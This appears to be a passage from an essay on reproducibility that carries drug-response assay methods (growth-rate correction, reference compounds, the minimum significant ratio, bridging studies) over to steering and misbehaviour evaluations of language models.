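Here k(c) is the growth rate at dose c and k(0) is the growth rate of the control. In both examples k(c)/k(0) is 0.5, so GR is 0.41. A GR of 1 means the drug has no effect, 0 means the number of cells stays constant, and a negative value means cells are dying faster than they divide. Clark, Hafner and colleagues (2017) explain in *GRcalculator* that a laboratory needs only one extra measurement, the number of cells when it adds the drug. The ratio k(c)/k(0) is then log(final treated count/starting count) divided by log(final control count/starting count).

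Arbitrary choices, such as how densely to plate the cells, can reportedly change an IC50 more than 100-fold. To see how, suppose a drug slows growth without killing cells, so that at dose c they grow at a rate of k(0) × S/(S + c), where k(0) is the untreated rate and S is the dose that halves it. If the control cells double n times during the assay, the IC50, meaning the dose at which the treated count is half the control count, is S/(n − 1). It therefore depends on how many times the control cells double as well as on the drug's effect on growth rate.

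| Doublings of the control | IC50 from cell counts | GR50 (dose at which GR is 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not reached at any dose | 0.71 S |
| 1.1 | 10 S | 0.71 S |
| 2 | S | 0.71 S |
| 3 | 0.5 S | 0.71 S |

The correction assumes steady growth and becomes unreliable when the control hardly grows, because it divides by the control's growth rate, which is then close to zero. Hafner, Heiser and colleagues (2017), in *Quantification of sensitivity and resistance of breast cancer cell lines*, discarded data if the control had doubled fewer than 0.3 times in three days, and later raised the cut-off to 0.9. Slow growth can be a serious limitation with tissue from patients. Sakshaug, Haukaas and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier for Patient-Derived Colorectal Tumoroid Drug Sensitivity*, used GR to compare tumours that grow at different rates, but had to exclude 19 of 38 samples because they grew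 too little or not at all.

*Gaps and paths forward in cancer pharmacology and translational research* (Hughes, Davenport and colleagues, 2026) reports that more laboratories now use the correction, but that IC50s for the same drug and cell line still vary significantly between studies.

### Five centres and one protocol

In *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays*, Niepel, Hafner and colleagues (2019) tried to remove the differences in advance. Five research centres received identical samples of one line of breast cells, the same stocks of eight drugs, the same growth supplements and a detailed protocol. All five used the growth-rate correction, but their first GR50s still differed by up to 200-fold.

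One centre then looked for the causes and found that another had used CellTiter-Glo, a popular kit that measures ATP, a molecule cells use to carry energy, instead of counting cells under a microscope as the protocol suggested. The two methods agree for some drugs and not for others, because a drug can change the size of a cell or how much ATP it contains. At the highest dose, GR, which runs from −1 to 1, differed between the methods by 0.61 for etoposide but only 0.03 for neratinib, so a pilot study with neratinib alone would have missed this disagreement.

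Image-analysis software caused another discrepancy. One centre's software counted some dead cells as living and some cells with several nuclei more than once. Niepel and colleagues reproduced the discrepancy in a single laboratory by changing only the software.

Differences in timing probably contributed too. Over 50 hours, the GR for etoposide stayed nearly constant at every dose, while for neratinib it ranged between 0 and 1. A small departure from the schedule would therefore affect the neratinib results but not the etoposide results.

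The dose range affected the fitted curves, but it did not cause the differences between centres, because they all used the same doses. With dasatinib, the response seemed to level off between 0.3 and 1 micromolar, but GR became negative at higher doses, so the plateau was false. Two screens with different top doses, such as GDSC and CCLE, could easily disagree for this reason.

Which centre did the test mattered more than genetic differences between stocks of the cell line, although Niepel and colleagues had expected those differences to be important. They concluded that "most examples of irreproducibility are themselves irreproducible" after failing to trace most individual outliers to a cause.

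By the end, 90% of the standard errors for GR50 across centres were within about 2.5-fold. This is not directly comparable with the original 200-fold figure, which was the largest gap between centres. A better comparison is the roughly 1.5-fold that a newly trained technician at the lead centre achieved by the same measure two years after the first tests. Part of the remaining difference arose because one centre still used CellTiter-Glo, the largest source of error that Niepel and colleagues could identify.

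They estimate that this kind of care adds about 20% to the cost of a large study. Other laboratories can't assume that their measurements are equally precise. *Preclinical drug screen identifies WEE1 inhibitor and vinca alkaloid* compared its errors with Niepel's, found them similar, and reduced its biological replicates from three to one. The comparison was sensible, but a laboratory with one replicate can no longer tell whether its errors have grown.

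### How a laboratory notices drift

Drug companies can't run a five-centre study every time they test a compound, so they rely on routine checks. The Assay Guidance Manual tells laboratories to include a reference compound in every run and treat it like the compounds under test. After each run, they plot the reference compound's log EC50 against the date. A slow drift may mean repeated freezing and thawing is degrading the compound, and a sudden jump may mean someone opened a new batch of an ingredient.

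For important assays, the Manual calls for a second reference compound, at least 100 times less potent than the first. If the measured potencies of both shift by the same factor, the potency ratio between compounds tested in the same run stays the same. If only one shifts, the assay has distorted part of the potency scale, which is a much bigger problem.

The reference compound also shows how large a difference between two drugs must be before anyone should believe it. The Assay Guidance Manual calls this the minimum significant ratio, or MSR:

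MSR = 10^(2√2 × s)

If s is the standard deviation of the reference compound's log10 EC50 across runs, the difference between two independent log10 EC50s has a standard deviation of √2 × s. About 95% of chance differences lie within two of these standard deviations, or 2√2 × s. Raising 10 to that power converts the limit into a ratio of EC50s.

The overall minimum significant ratio (MSR), which includes variation between runs, should be at most 7.5. This limit comes from one company's experience rather than statistical theory, and it is generous, since in an assay that barely meets it, one drug could look seven times as potent as another by chance. For compounds tested in the same run, the limit is 3, because anything that shifts the whole run affects them equally.

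Careful laboratories can achieve an MSR well below the ceiling. *Retrospective assessment of rat liver microsomal stability at NCATS* reports on an assay that measures how quickly liver enzymes break down a drug. The laboratory put six reference compounds on every plate and ran 600 experiments over eight years. The MSR was between 1.7 and 2.1 for four of the compounds. The other two broke down too slowly for the assay to measure, so they had no MSR. Reference compounds can also fail. In *Targeting neddylation and sumoylation in chemoresistant triple negative breast cancer*, one set of plates did badly on a quality check because the control compound had not reached the wells.

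When a laboratory changes its protocol, it runs a bridging study. For a moderate change, such as a new batch of an important ingredient, it tests 20 to 30 compounds of widely different potency under the old and new protocols. It then calculates the average ratio of the two potencies. Dividing and multiplying that average by the MSR from the same comparison gives the limits of agreement, which must both lie between 1/3 and 3. In one of the Manual's examples, the average ratio is 0.90 and the MSR is 1.86, so the limits are 0.48 and 1.67 and the assay passes.

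A change in the data analysis needs no new experiment, because the laboratory can apply both methods to data it already has.

### The same faults in model evaluations

Most of the causes that Niepel and colleagues found have counterparts in language model evaluations. Bhandari and Wade's multiple-choice exam was a substitute assay that missed an effect, since its scores stayed flat while steering damaged written maths. A judge model corresponds to the image software, and Messing's results show how much the choice of judge and its instructions matter. The prompts are part of the protocol, and changing them from chat to agent form shifted Pinto's EC50s.

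Differences between testing organisations are harder to interpret. When Naam compared METR's time horizons with AI companies' internal figures, the tasks, the scoring and the agents' tools probably all differed, as so much did between GDSC and CCLE. We therefore can't tell from the comparison which of them caused the gap. Evaluators could find the cause by using Niepel's design. Several of them would receive the same model weights, steering vector, prompts and written protocol, compare their first results, and then change one step at a time.

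### A frozen model as the reference compound

A model with downloadable weights would make a good reference compound. An evaluator can keep an exact copy for years, whereas a company may update a hosted model or withdraw it. The copy also isn't trained further, so test questions that leak later can't affect its score. If its score changes, the cause must be the prompts, the software, the grader or chance.

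For steering, the evaluator would keep one model and one vector, and measure their dose–response curve with every new batch of tests. Suppose six batches give EC50s of 2.0, 2.3, 1.8, 2.6, 2.1 and 1.7. The standard deviation of their base-10 logarithms is 0.068, so the MSR is 1.56. If two vectors were tested in different batches, the larger EC50 would have to exceed the smaller by more than 56% for the difference to be statistically significant. Six batches give only a rough estimate of the MSR, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 3.0.

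For a benchmark score, a difference in points makes more sense than a ratio. If the frozen model's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between batches, the difference between two models tested in different batches should be at least 4.2 points (2√2 × 1.5) before it is treated as more than batch variation.

A frozen model can only reveal faults that affect it. If an evaluator shortens the time limit, a small model that answers at once will score the same as before, while a model that reasons for an hour will fail. The reference model therefore has to resemble the models under test, and it will go out of date as they improve. Pharmacologists have the same problem when their drugs become more potent. The Assay Guidance Manual suggests running the old and new reference compounds side by side for six runs and, in assays with two references, keeping the old one as the second reference.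 An evaluator could do the same with an older and a newer open-weight model.

### Old and new graders on the same answers

Changing the grader is a change in data analysis, so an evaluator can compare the old and new graders without generating new text. Both graders score the same saved answers, and the evaluator refits each curve. The answers should come from every dose, because a grader's error rate can change with the dose. They should also come from many models or vectors, for the same reason that a pilot with neratinib was not enough. If the old grader is a hosted model, the evaluator has to make this comparison before the company retires it.

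Suppose the old grader missed many refusals, as Khan's keyword classifier did, and the new one catches them all. If the old grader missed the same share at every dose, relative EC50s from the two graders are still comparable, but refusal rates are not.

Changing the prompt format or the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) changes what the model writes, so the evaluator needs new answers under both conditions, as a laboratory needs new measurements when it changes an ingredient. In Pinto's chat and agent results, for example, the average ratio of agent EC50 to chat EC50 is 0.70 across the six cases that passed the validity check, with limits of agreement of 0.30 and 1.6. The lower limit is just below 1/3, so the two settings narrowly fail the Manual's rule for interchangeability. But six cases are far fewer than the 20 to 30 that the rule requires, so this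 result could easily change with more data.

### Correcting for the length of a test

The growth-rate correction removes the effect of how many times the cells divided. The number of turns in a conversation can distort the results of language model tests in much the same way. If a steered model has a 5% chance of misbehaving on each turn, independently of the others, it misbehaves at least once in 40% of 10-turn conversations and 87% of 40-turn ones.

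The ED50 also changes. Suppose the chance of misbehaving on one turn follows a Hill curve from 0 to 1 with a slope of 1 and an ED50 of 10. The dose at which half of 10-turn conversations contain some misbehaviour is then 0.72, about 14 times lower. Two evaluators could correctly report ED50s of 10 and 0.72 for the same model and vector.

An evaluator who knows the share P of conversations with misbehaviour and their length n can recover the rate per turn:

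rate per turn = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

The formula assumes a constant rate per turn, just as GR assumes steady growth. A model that has misbehaved once may be more likely to do so again, but this doesn't affect the result because P counts only the first time. The formula fails if the risk builds up during a conversation, or if some prompts are much riskier than others. It also gives no useful value when P is 100%. An evaluator can check the assumption by running the frozen reference model in short and long conversations and comparing the rates per turn.
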